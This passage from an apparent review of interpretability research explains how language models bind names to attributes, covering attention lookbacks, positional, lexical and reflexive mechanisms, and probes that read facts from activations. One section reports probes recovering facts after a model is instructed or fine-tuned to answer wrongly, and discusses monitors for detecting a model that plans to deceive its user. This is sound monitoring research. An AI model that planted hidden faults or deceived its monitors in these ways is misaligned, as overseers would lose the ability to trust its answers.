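4. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward.

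The matching uses the ordinary arithmetic of attention. Let $r_t$ be the residual stream at the question and $r_s$ the residual stream at a token in the story. A head multiplies each by a matrix of trained weights and compares the results:

$$q_t = W_Q r_t, \qquad k_s = W_K r_s, \qquad \alpha_{t\to s} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each of the vectors $q_t$ and $k_s$, and $\alpha_{t\to s}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to token $s$. The head then copies information from each token in proportion to its share. The pointer and the address can differ, as long as their product is large after the two multiplications. Unlike a computer's memory, which requires an exact address match, attention only requires one match to be much stronger than the others.

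Prakash and colleagues think models learn this pattern because they read a story before they know what the question will be. Storing addresses beside useful information takes less computation than working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

For the drinks, their reference program uses two lookbacks. In simplified form it reads:

```
1  number the characters, objects and drinks in order of mention
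2  address[drink] = (number of its character, number of its object)
3  pointer = (number of the character asked about,
              number of the object asked about)
4  k = number of the drink whose address equals pointer
5  print(the drink whose number is k)
```

Line 4 is the binding lookback, and its payload is only a number. Line 5 is the answer lookback, which uses that number as a new pointer and returns the word "coffee".

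To test line 5, the researchers ran a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The question is the same, but the right answer changes from "coffee" to "tea". They then copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the original. When they copied at layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea", so the last token already held the drink. When they copied between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer". That is wrong for both stories, but the program predicts it because the second story's pointer means "first drink", and the first drink in the original is beer.

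Swapping activations at the drink words provides evidence for the addresses. The second story here had the same people and drinks but reversed the order of the two sentences. The researchers replaced the activations at "beer" in the original story with those at "beer" in the reversed one, and did the same for "coffee". Each word kept its meaning but received the other word's order information, and the model changed its answer from "coffee" to "beer". This worked best in layers 33 to 38.

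Swapping the order information at the characters and objects had a similar effect in layers 20 to 34, but only when the researchers froze the activations at the drinks. Without the freeze, the swap changed both the address and the pointer, so they still matched and the answer stayed the same. For the same reason, renaming the variable `bob` on every line of a program doesn't change its output.

Each of these experiments used 80 pairs of stories on which the model answered correctly. The same patterns appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and Qwen2.5-14B also used both lookbacks in stories with three characters, objects and drinks. In an existing set of more natural stories, Llama-3-70B seemed to use the same kinds of pointer, but stored them in different directions of its activations. A program dereferences every address with the same instruction, but it is not yet clear whether the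 model has one general method or several similar ones for different kinds of text.

The lookbacks are better evidence of dereferencing, the second test, than the tag exchanges in short lists. The swap in layers 34 to 52 is made when the model has a pointer but not yet a value. The two lookbacks also form a short chain, since the result of the first is the pointer for the second. But that intermediate result is a number the model assigned, not another name as in `carol : Country = bob`.

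The closest equivalent to that line is a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions. To say what Bob believes is in the cup, the model has to use information about Carla. Prakash and colleagues found a third lookback, in which the model processes the question by retrieving information from the sentence about who can see whom. They suspect that this information is Carla's order number but could not determine this with two characters. None of their models answered such questions consistently with three characters.

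### Three programs with one variable each

Both accounts so far depend on order. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether order is enough in lists of up to 20 groups. A group is a set of entities bound together in one clause, such as "Tim loves tea". They compared three programs, each with a single intermediate variable that holds whatever the program uses to find the answer.

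- In the positional mechanism, the variable $P$ holds the index of the group that contains the word in the question. The program returns the answer from group number $P$.
- In the lexical mechanism, the variable $L$ holds the queried word itself. The program returns the answer from whichever group contains that word.
- In the reflexive mechanism, the variable $R$ holds a pointer to the answer's own token. The program returns that token if it occurs in the text, and otherwise returns nothing.

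All three mechanisms give the right answer on any ordinary list, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of texts so that a single swap would produce a different answer under each mechanism. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the last token's activations from the second text into the original at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

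| Mechanism | What the swap brings in | Where it leads in the original | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | group 2 | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical | the name Ann | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| None of these | nothing | Tim loves tea | tea |

In the full experiments, the three predictions could fall on any group, which let the researchers measure the strength of each mechanism at every place in the list.

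### Why a model would need a pointer to the answer

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the answer comes before the word given in the question. A program that can find Tim's drink from the name "Tim" does not need a pointer to "tea". But in "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the question gives "tea" and the answer is the earlier word, "Tim". The lexical mechanism would have to match "tea", carried by the last token, to an address at "Tim". Information in these models only moves from left to right, so "Tim" cannot hold anything about the tea that follows it.

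The proposed solution has four steps.

1. The token "Tim" produces a pointer to itself.
2. The model copies the pointer forward to "tea" in the list.
3. The word "tea" in the question retrieves the pointer from "tea" in the list, and passes it to the last token.
4. The last token follows the pointer back to "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the third step by blocking attention in gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google. When the answer came before the queried word, they blocked that word from attending to its earlier occurrence in the list and to the token just after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. When the answer came after the queried word, accuracy was still 90 per cent even when they blocked that word from attending to any of the entities in the list, at any layer. This difference is expected, because the reflexive mechanism depends on a pointer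 retrieved from the list, while the lexical mechanism uses only the queried word.

But the model could have copied the name "Tim" forward instead of a pointer to it. The swap in the table doesn't rule this out, because the reflexive prediction, "pie", is also the right answer to the second text. If the last token already held the word "pie", copying its activations would give the same result.

To separate the two, the researchers chose second texts whose answer was missing from the original. In their example, Ann now loves cod. If the last token holds the answer, the swap should make the model say "cod". If it holds a pointer, the reflexive mechanism should return nothing, because "cod" is not in the original. The model did not give the missing word. The researchers then repeated the swap one layer later, when the model had already retrieved its answer. This time it gave the missing word,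 so the first result was not caused by a general tendency to avoid words absent from the text.

A similar test worked for the lexical mechanism. The question in the second text was about Max, who does not appear in the original, so his name matched no group there. In both tests the model fell back on position, and its answers scattered around the group at that position. A typed program would stop with an error if it tried to use a name it had never declared. The model instead returned some other group's value, although an experimenter had to create the missing reference artificially.

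These tests strengthen the evidence on dereferencing, because both the name and the pointer lose their effect once the thing they refer to is gone. However, the tests involve only one link at a time.

### Results with twenty groups

In gemma-2-2b-it, with 20 groups, position controlled the answers almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. Its influence dropped between the ends, and in the middle of the list it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers. Name and pointer accounted for many of the rest. The remaining answers matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions and usually came from a group near the one that position indicated. So the model had some information about position, but not enough to pick out a single group.

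How much the model relied on the name or the pointer depended on the answer's position in its group. In lists such as "John performed rock music on the piano", a question could ask for the person, the style or the instrument. For answers at the start of the group, the model relied mainly on the pointer, which fits the argument about left-to-right attention. For answers at the end it relied mainly on the name, and for those in between it used both.

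The mechanisms also affected one another. When the name led to a group near the positional one, the name had a stronger effect than usual and position had a weaker one. When the name and the pointer led to neighbouring groups, the pointer suppressed the name's effect.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same overall pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it on all ten tasks and the other seven models on two. Random changes of wording, such as "was left in" for "is in", made no difference. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the test of position in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and also found that position described the model well at the ends of the list and poorly in the middle.

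Longer lists also make the text longer, so the researchers padded shorter lists with filler to match the length of a 20-group list. The results stayed close to those for unpadded lists with the same number of groups. The number of bindings therefore seems to matter more than the distance between them, at least in texts of this length.

This helps explain why studies of two or three groups found order sufficient, since both groups in a list of two are at an end, where position is most reliable. This also fits the earlier suggestion that binding ID vectors become crowded as a list grows.

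There is also some direct evidence that attention compares order and name separately. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) studies the vectors that attention heads multiply together, $q_t$ and $k_s$ in the notation above. To isolate the part that depends on the name, it compares each prompt with a copy that asks about a different item. It finds that order and name have separate subspaces (sets of directions), and that the name subspace has more dimensions. This seems reasonable, since a model must distinguish far more words than list positions.

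### A weighted mixture of the three

If all three mechanisms act at once, a better description of the model should combine them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give each group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups to which position, name and pointer lead. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}$ equals 1 for the group that the name leads to and 0 for every other group, so the name adds to one score only. The pointer works in the same way. Position adds a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$, which is centred on $i_P$ and spills over into neighbouring groups. Its width depends on the place in the list:

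$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma,$$

where $n$ is the number of groups. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to 1, turns them into probabilities.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the width matters. Suppose $w_{\text{pos}}$ is 10 and the other two terms are ignored. With a width of 0.5, the indicated group scores 7.98 and each of its neighbours 1.08, which makes it about 1,000 times as probable as either of them. With a width of 3, the scores are 1.33 and 1.26, and the indicated group is only about 7 per cent more probable than either neighbour. A name that adds 3 to one group's score would then easily make that group the most probable.

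To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 swaps for every combination of the three indices and averaged the resulting probabilities, which gave 8,000 distributions for 20 groups. They used 70 per cent of these to set the weights and split the rest between validation and testing. The formula has 44 adjustable numbers (one weight for position, 20 each for name and pointer, and three for the width), too few to memorise the data.

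The table shows how closely several versions matched gemma-2-2b-it's answers on the music task, by the answer's position in its group. The score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they have no overlap.

| Version | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
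| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position has no spread | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Name removed | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Pointer removed | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position removed | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position alone, with spread | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position alone, without spread | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full mixture averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position without spread and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Position without spread does worse than guessing because it puts all its probability on one group, and the measure penalises this heavily whenever the model chooses another. The comparison is rather harsh on the positional account, since letting position spread raises its average to about 0.76. Much of the older account's shortfall therefore came from not allowing for imprecision, and adding name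 and pointer makes up most of the rest. In qwen2.5-7b-it, the full mixture scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on the same task.

The researchers fitted the formula to averages over many swaps, which smooth out whatever was peculiar to each text, so a similarity of 0.95 does not mean that it predicts 95 per cent of individual answers. They also deliberately made the three mechanisms disagree, whereas in ordinary use all three lead to the same group and their scores add up. When they made position agree with whichever of the other two mattered more for the question, gemma-2-2b-it consistently gave the answer those two indicated.

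### Filler text and "lost in the middle"

Real documents rarely list their facts one after another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested gemma-2-2b-it on the boxes task with filler text between the groups. They wrote 1,000 sentences that contain nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", and increased the filler up to 500 tokens after each group, or about 10,000 in a list of 20.

The model's relative reliance on each mechanism barely changed until the text was about ten times its original length. Beyond that, the name lost influence and the model relied slightly more on position, although the position information was becoming less precise. At 10,000 tokens, this information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half.

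The researchers suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect, which Liu and colleagues described in 2024. Language models often make worse use of information in the middle of a long text than of information near either end. If the name weakens as the text grows and position is imprecise except near the ends, a model has few reliable cues for finding items in the middle. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured which mechanism determined the answer after a swap, in one small model on one task. Confirming it would require showing that models make mistakes where the mechanisms are weak, and that strengthening a mechanism prevents those mistakes.

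### Whether the mixture is a program with variables

The mixture qualifies in the formal sense used by Geiger and colleagues, because it has three intermediate variables with definite sets of values and a rule that computes the output from them. The rule may be any function, including a weighted sum that includes a bell curve. The objection from flexible maps also doesn't apply to these experiments, because the researchers copied whole activations. They fitted the weights afterwards, to describe how the model resolves a conflict that the swaps had already revealed.

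But $P$, $L$ and $R$ describe the item to be retrieved, so they are not counterparts of `alice` and `bob`, which hold values such as a country. In the reference program they would correspond to the word `bob` inside `print(bob)`, together with the memory address it stands for. A running program needs only one of these, because the compiler has already made sure that name and address agree. The language model uses three descriptions of the same target and adds up the evidence for each. This is closer to a search engine that scores records on several criteria and returns the one with the highest total.

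One could reply that ordinary computers are approximate too. The voltages in a memory chip vary a little, but engineers still call what they store a variable because the gap between a 0 and a 1 is wide enough to make errors very rare. By that standard, the language model has variables whenever the right group wins by a wide margin. In the attention experiments, gemma-2-2b-it answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly when nothing was blocked, even though it tracks position poorly.

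The fifth test, exact retrieval, is harder to meet on these terms. Chip designers keep the margin the same for every address, and declaring another variable does not shrink it. In the mixture, the margin depends on a group's place in the list and on the list's length. The bell curve for position is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle, and the middle gets worse as the list grows from 3 groups to 20. The weights for name and pointer also vary by place and are lower at the start of the list. High accuracy at 20 groups shows that name and pointer can make up for the loss at that size, but it gives no reason to expect that they always will.

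Another option is to keep an exact program and limit the inputs it is supposed to describe. *Bucketing the Good Apples* does this by sorting inputs according to where a proposed program matches the network. The purely positional program fits best on inputs that ask about groups near the ends of the list. The mixture covers the whole list, but it gives only a probability for each answer, whereas `print(bob)` has one output.

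## Probes of single tokens: what is stored and what is used

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the text from the activations at one token. Unlike swaps, which detect only information that affects the answer, a probe can detect information whether or not the model uses it. If a linear probe can predict Alice's country from the activations at the full stop after Bob's sentence, then those activations contain information about her country in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

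*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, points out that a successful probe may have found only something that correlates with the property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech. Even if the probe has found the property itself, later layers may never use it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this limitation as a reliance on information rather than use. A probe for binding must also recover how the items are paired, not just the items. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) therefore trains one set of probes on whether the text mentions an object anywhere and another on whether the object is in the box the question asks about.

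It can be hard to tell whether a model uses what a probe finds. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied networks that process strings of brackets. A probe could estimate nesting depth, but removing this information from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Changes to the query and key vectors still suggested that attention heads were using it. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, pushing activations along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but replacing the whole state did have an effect at certain layers. An informal blog post by jackransome, *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, reports a similar mismatch for order of mention in Qwen3-14B. Probes found a tidy curve that had no causal role, while a search guided by the model's answers found a different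 curve, whose shape depended on how many people the text mentioned.

### Two characters at one token

In the mechanisms described so far, each token holds information about its own group. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether a token can also hold information about another group. They ran 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, through Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. Each character's four-sentence description implied one of 15 traits, such as calm, honest or athletic. They recorded the activations in layer 45 at the full stop of every sentence, which gave 32 vectors per prompt.

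At each full stop, their probe has to predict the trait of every character described so far. If Bob comes after Alice, it must find both Alice's trait and Bob's in the activations at Bob's full stops. An ordinary linear probe would assume that "calm" looks the same whoever is calm. The multi-slot probe instead has four linear classifiers, which all the characters share, and a router for each character that decides how much weight each classifier gets. For character $e$ and activation $h$, it computes

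$$\alpha_e = \text{softmax}(R_e^\top h), \qquad z_k = W_k^\top h, \qquad p_e = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4}\alpha_{e,k}\, z_k\Big).$$

Here $z_k$ contains classifier $k$'s scores for the 15 traits, $\alpha_{e,k}$ is the router's weight for that classifier, and $p_e$ is the final prediction. Bogdan and Lindsey trained the classifiers and routers together on 80 per cent of the prompts and tested them on the rest. They did not assign a specialisation to any classifier.

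The classifiers specialised anyway, with one predicting the trait of the character the text was describing and another predicting the trait of the character described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. Accuracy was almost perfect for the current character and high for the previous one. It fell sharply for earlier characters, except for the first in the list, whose trait could still be predicted far into the text.

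Although the overall scores look low, those for one and two classifiers are roughly what one would expect if one classifier handled the current character and the other the previous one. A probe with one classifier was right 29.7 per cent of the time, compared with 47.0 per cent for two and 56.3 per cent for four. Each prompt calls for 144 predictions, of which only 32 are about the current character and 28 about the previous one. A probe that always got the current character right and otherwise guessed among the 15 traits would score about 27 per cent, and getting the previous character right as well would raise this to about 46 per cent.

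The two slots use different directions. Their weights correlate at only 0.11, so "the current character is tall" and "the previous character is tall" look quite different in the activations. Bogdan and Lindsey checked whether one slot might be a rotated copy of the other. If it were, traits with similar weights in one slot would also have similar weights in the other, but the two patterns of similarity correlated at only 0.34. The same two slots appeared in Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Training a separate classifier for every combination of character and position gave similar results, so the result doesn't depend on the routers.

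### Which questions use the prior-entity slot

Bogdan and Lindsey ran four experiments, with 200 trials each, to test whether the model uses the prior-entity slot. They used lists of six characters, with one short sentence giving each character a trait. In the example used here, the characters are, in order, Zed, Alice (tall), Bob (cool), Carol (funny), David and Elaine.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked the model who came after Alice. They made a second text in which Alice and Carol had swapped places, so that the right answer was David. They then copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second text into the original. This left the activations at Alice's and Carol's sentences unchanged, but Bob's tokens now recorded Carol as the previous character, and David's recorded Alice. The model's preference shifted from Bob towards David. Copying only the key vectors,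 which determine where attention goes, had more effect than copying only the value vectors, which determine what information it retrieves. The model seems to attend to a token whose previous character is Alice and return the character described there.

In the second experiment, the model had to report whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. The researchers averaged the activations at trait words whose previous character had a given trait, and used differences between these averages to edit the prior-entity slot. They didn't copy activations from a text with a conflict, because the copy might include the model's conclusion that there was one. At "cool", for example, they subtracted the average for "the previous character is tall" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse edit made it less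 likely. The edit worked at the input to the MLPs, which process each position separately, but not in the key and value vectors. This suggests that the MLPs compare the two characters at Bob's own token.

The prior-entity slot had almost no effect in the other two experiments, which asked for facts about one character. The first asked whether anyone in the list was tall. No character was tall in the original text, but Alice was tall in the second. Copying the second text's activations at Alice's sentence into the original made the model more likely to answer yes. Copying those at Bob's sentence made almost no difference, although a probe can read Alice's trait there. The other experiment asked the model to name the tall character, and the second text swapped Alice's and Carol's traits. Copying the activations at Alice's and Carol's sentences moved the answer towards Carol, but copying those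 at Bob's and David's did not. Bogdan and Lindsey also briefly mention an experiment in which the model recited the whole list, and editing the prior-entity slot had no effect there either.

In the naming task, the model may have used Alice's own tokens, which still recorded that she was tall, instead of the conflicting record at Bob's tokens. This explanation is weaker for the question about whether anyone was tall, because only the copied activations at Bob's sentence then recorded a tall character. A search that could read the prior-entity slot should have found that record. The open-weight models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested also did badly on sentences that put two bindings on one token, although some newer closed models did well.

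### A store that only some operations can read

Once a program variable has a value, any later line within its scope can read it. In the reference program, `print(bob)` reads the same location as a line that compares `bob` with `alice` or a loop that searches for anyone in Thailand. The language model can use the prior-entity slot to compare neighbours and to find who comes next, but not to find a trait or its owner. The slot is more like a temporary value inside a processor, such as the intermediate sum when adding three numbers. The processor uses that sum, but it has no name in the program and other lines cannot read it.

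The current-entity slot is closer to a variable. Changing the activations at a character's own tokens affected the model's answers to the question about sequence and both questions about traits. The evidence from conflict detection is less clear, because editing the current-entity slot in either direction made the model more likely to report a conflict. Bogdan and Lindsey suspect that both edits simply degraded its performance.

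Having two copies also complicates the first test, whether a value can be replaced cleanly. Suppose an experimenter replaces "tall" at Alice's tokens and freezes everything after them. The answer to a question about who is tall should follow the new value, but the MLPs at Bob's tokens have already compared Bob with the old value. The model could then give inconsistent answers about Alice. In the program, line 4 changes the only copy of `bob`, so every later line reads Peru.

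For the second test, answering "Who came after Alice?" involves following a link from one character to the next rather than from a name to its value. The question closest to `print(bob)` depends only on the current-entity slot.

### Reading whole facts

The multi-slot probe finds traits, and its routers are tied to positions in the list, so it never reads a character's name. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) had tried to recover complete facts, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist), from a model's activations on "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Their model was Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-trained version of Llama 2.

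Their texts drew on 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. That allows 4,260 different facts, and training a classifier for each would be laborious. A propositional probe builds the facts from smaller parts:

1. A name probe checks every token and finds Greg and Laura. It has one vector for each name and returns nothing if no name scores above a threshold.
2. Three similar probes look for countries, foods and occupations. The occupation probe finds "nurse" and "physicist".
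3. For each value, the method chooses the name whose activation has the most similar binding information.
4. The kind of value determines the relation, so an occupation always gives a WorksAs fact.

The last step works only because each kind of value has one possible relation in these texts. The method could not distinguish "Greg lives in Italy" from "Greg has left Italy".

Step 3 requires a way to isolate the binding information. Feng and colleagues started with texts about two people and two countries, and moved the tags to their midpoint so that the model could no longer tell which person went with which country. They then considered adding a small vector $x$ at a name and another, $y$, at a country. Let $F(x,y)$ be the average probability that the model gives the right country. Tagging only the name doesn't help, because there is nothing for the tag to match, so what matters is the joint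 effect of $x$ and $y$. The mixed second derivatives measure this effect:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}, \qquad H = U S V^\top.$$

The second equation is a singular value decomposition, which breaks $H$ into pairs of directions, one for names (in $U$) and one for attributes (in $V$), and ranks the pairs by the strength of their joint effect (in $S$). The strongest 50 directions, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace. The similarity between the activations $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ at two tokens is

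$$d(Z_s,Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t,$$

calculated in layer 15 and using only those 50 directions.

Suppose the subspace has two directions, with invented weights of 4 and 1 in $S^2$. Let Greg's coordinates be (1, 0.5), the nurse's (0.9, 0.4) and the physicist's (−1, 0.3). Greg's similarity to the nurse is 4 × 1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.8, and his similarity to the physicist is 4 × 1 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −3.85. The method therefore identifies Greg as the nurse.

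Feng and colleagues also tested the subspace with swaps. In texts about three people, they exchanged the parts of two names' activations that lay within the subspace, then checked whether those two people had exchanged countries while the third kept his own. A 50-dimensional subspace was enough, while random subspaces of any size failed. This is a good result on the first test, and it extends to a third person even though they had derived the subspace from texts with only two. But the similarity measure did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third. They suggest that some of the 50 dimensions have nothing to do with binding, which would do little harm in a swap but add noise to the measure. Here the model uses information that the probe reads poorly, whereas it often ignores the prior-entity slot, which is easy to read.

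The subspace also provides some evidence on the second test. When a text introduced Greg and Laura and then mentioned "the former" and "the latter", each phrase had high similarity to the right person, whichever phrase came first. The model had apparently resolved each reference while processing the text and given the phrase the same tag as the name. This resembles `carol : Country = bob` in a language that copies Bob's country into `carol` when the line runs, so a later query about `carol` doesn't need to go through `bob`.

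### Decoded facts and the model's answers

Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple template sentences about two people, with six facts per text. They tested the probes on the same kind of text, on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model directly about each fact.

They also tried to make the model answer wrongly. In one test, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text. In another, they trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as an attacker might to plant a hidden fault. The table gives two scores. "All correct" is the share of texts for which the method returned exactly the right six facts. "Overlap" is the number of correct facts returned divided by the number of different facts in the returned and correct sets combined. For example, if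 the method returns five correct facts and one wrong one, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text | Asking: all correct | Asking: overlap | Probes: all correct | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Templates, "opposite" instruction | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stories, "opposite" instruction | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
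| Spanish, "opposite" instruction | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, after training on wrong answers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

In ordinary stories, the probes recovered most facts but got all six right in only about 55 per cent of texts. Much of the loss came from failing to recognise the words. The four concept probes found the complete set of names, foods, countries and occupations in 99, 85, 92 and 88 per cent of texts respectively. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed in about 68 per cent of texts, so errors in matching values to people would account for only the drop from 68 to 55. On template texts, replacing the binding subspace with a random one reduced the overlap to 0.33, about what one would get by finding the right values and guessing who owned them.

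The instruction to answer the opposite barely affected the probes' results. It came before the facts, so it could have changed how the model represented everything after it, but the probes could still read the correct bindings when the model answered wrongly. Training the model to give wrong answers had a larger effect. The probes still recovered many of the facts, but they recovered all six in only 9 per cent of texts, down from 26 per cent before that training.

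A third test concerned gender stereotypes. In one example, the text says that the CEO lives in Canada and that the person living in Canada is female, so the model has to connect the CEO to "female" through the country. Tulu-2-13B and the probe were both less accurate when the right answer went against the stereotype, but the probe was much less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects both the binding and the way the model later answers questions about it. The facts a probe decodes can therefore be wrong for the same reasons as the model's answers.

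### Later tests of what probes can recover

These experiments used texts about two people and a model based on one from 2023. Researchers have since tested parts of the approach on newer models. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes that models store bindings in cells indexed by entity and relation. It repeated the comparison on the CEO texts and again found that the binding subspace made the answers more robust, particularly against the stereotype.

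Feng and colleagues hoped their probes could eventually monitor a model while it runs. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) examined another candidate for monitoring, the "verbalizable workspace". This is a small part of the residual stream whose directions correspond to words in the model's vocabulary. They asked whether it records who did what to whom. A monitor would need this information to distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model. Their sentences were about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and balanced the roles across word orders and grammatical constructions.

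Dawlah and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. At the last token of the sentence, a probe of the full residual stream identified a person's role correctly 98 to 99 per cent of the time. A probe of the workspace alone was correct 57 to 59 per cent of the time, no better than a probe of a random subspace of the same size. However, when they trained the probe on some pairs of people and tested it on another, accuracy from the full residual stream fell to 28 per cent, below chance. They attribute this to the probing set-up, but the probe had clearly not learned a way of reading roles that works for anyone.

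They also removed the ten most active workspace directions at the person's own token. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, this lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 99 to 74 per cent, while accuracy on questions that only required recalling a participant stayed at 92 per cent. Removing random directions barely lowered accuracy. Qwen3.6-27B showed no comparable effect, and in Gemma-3-12B the same change also harmed recall. Even in Gemma-3-27B-IT, a probe of the workspace at the person's token identified roles for new pairs no better than chance. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the model makes no use of the activations being probed.

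## Probes of relations and source code: whether types are represented

Feng and colleagues' propositional probes could identify each relation from the type of its value, because each type occurred with only one relation. This shortcut fails when a text says both where Sean was born and where he lives now, since both values are cities.

Programmers use "typed" in several senses. In the reference program, `bob = 7` causes an error because `bob` accepts only countries. A record type gives a group of values named fields, so `jose.born` and `jose.home` are stored separately. A compiler can also infer from `n = 5` that `n` holds an integer, even in a language that allows the next line to assign a word to `n`. The third test concerns only the type error. A model could keep fields separate, or represent a value as an integer, and still let a variable take a value of any type.

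### Fields of a record

Dai and colleagues had earlier found a direction in a model's activations that sorts items by order of mention. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, the same researchers looked for a second direction that would sort relations. Each of their texts describes three entities through four relations, so there are twelve values to distinguish. In the texts about cities, each person has a birthplace, a current home, a city he loves and a city he dislikes. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the facts as short stories, 1,000 for each of five topics.

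The researchers numbered the entities and the relations in the order the text introduces them. Each value then has a pair of indices, which they call a cell. With two people and two relations, the cells match the fields of two records:

```
sean = {born: Phoenix, home: Perm}      cells (1,1) and (1,2)
jose = {born: Austin,  home: Berlin}    cells (2,1) and (2,2)
print(jose.home)
```

Researchers took the layer 15 activation at each value's token in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and fitted a partial least squares regression, which finds the few directions that best predict both the value's entity index and its relation index. Two to five directions were enough to predict both almost perfectly. Plotted along the first two directions, the values formed a rough grid, with entities along one side and relations along the other.

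To test whether the models use this grid, the researchers asked questions that gave the relation by example, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, so the answer is Berlin. A direct question about where Jose lives would have let the models find the same phrase in the story and copy the next word.

They ran three interventions:

1. They moved the activation at a value's token across 10,000 points of the grid, in 50 texts. The model gave the value its highest score when the activation was in the value's own cell, and the score fell smoothly outside it.
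2. They changed one index and left the other alone. If the example is Sean and Phoenix, the answer should be Austin, Jose's birthplace. Moving the relation index at "Phoenix" from 1 to 2 should change the answer to Berlin. In both models and all five subjects, the score of the old answer fell and that of the predicted answer rose. Changing the entity index at the name in the question, or either index at the last token, had the corresponding effect.
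3. They disturbed the activations along the grid's directions. Accuracy fell steadily as the disturbance grew, while disturbances in random directions made little difference.

The researchers searched for the strength of the second intervention, and they reported changes in score rather than the share of answers that changed. The result therefore shows that the indices affect the answer, but not how reliably an intervention can redirect it.

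One important resemblance between a cell and a field is that the relation index doesn't simply follow word order. The researchers reordered the facts about the second and third entities, so that a text might give Jose's home before his birthplace. Directions fitted to the reordered texts still predicted the original indices fairly well, and vice versa, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect). The first entity seems to set the order of the relations for the others, rather as a record type is declared once and then reused. The indices also held in texts where some entities lacked some relations, with an $R^2$ of about 0.95 across 13 arrangements.

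The grid also works well for reading bindings. On the texts about the CEO and the nurse, it identified the right person 95 per cent of the time when the answer fitted the gender stereotype and 94 per cent when it didn't. The binding subspace of Feng and colleagues scored about 93 and 83 per cent respectively.

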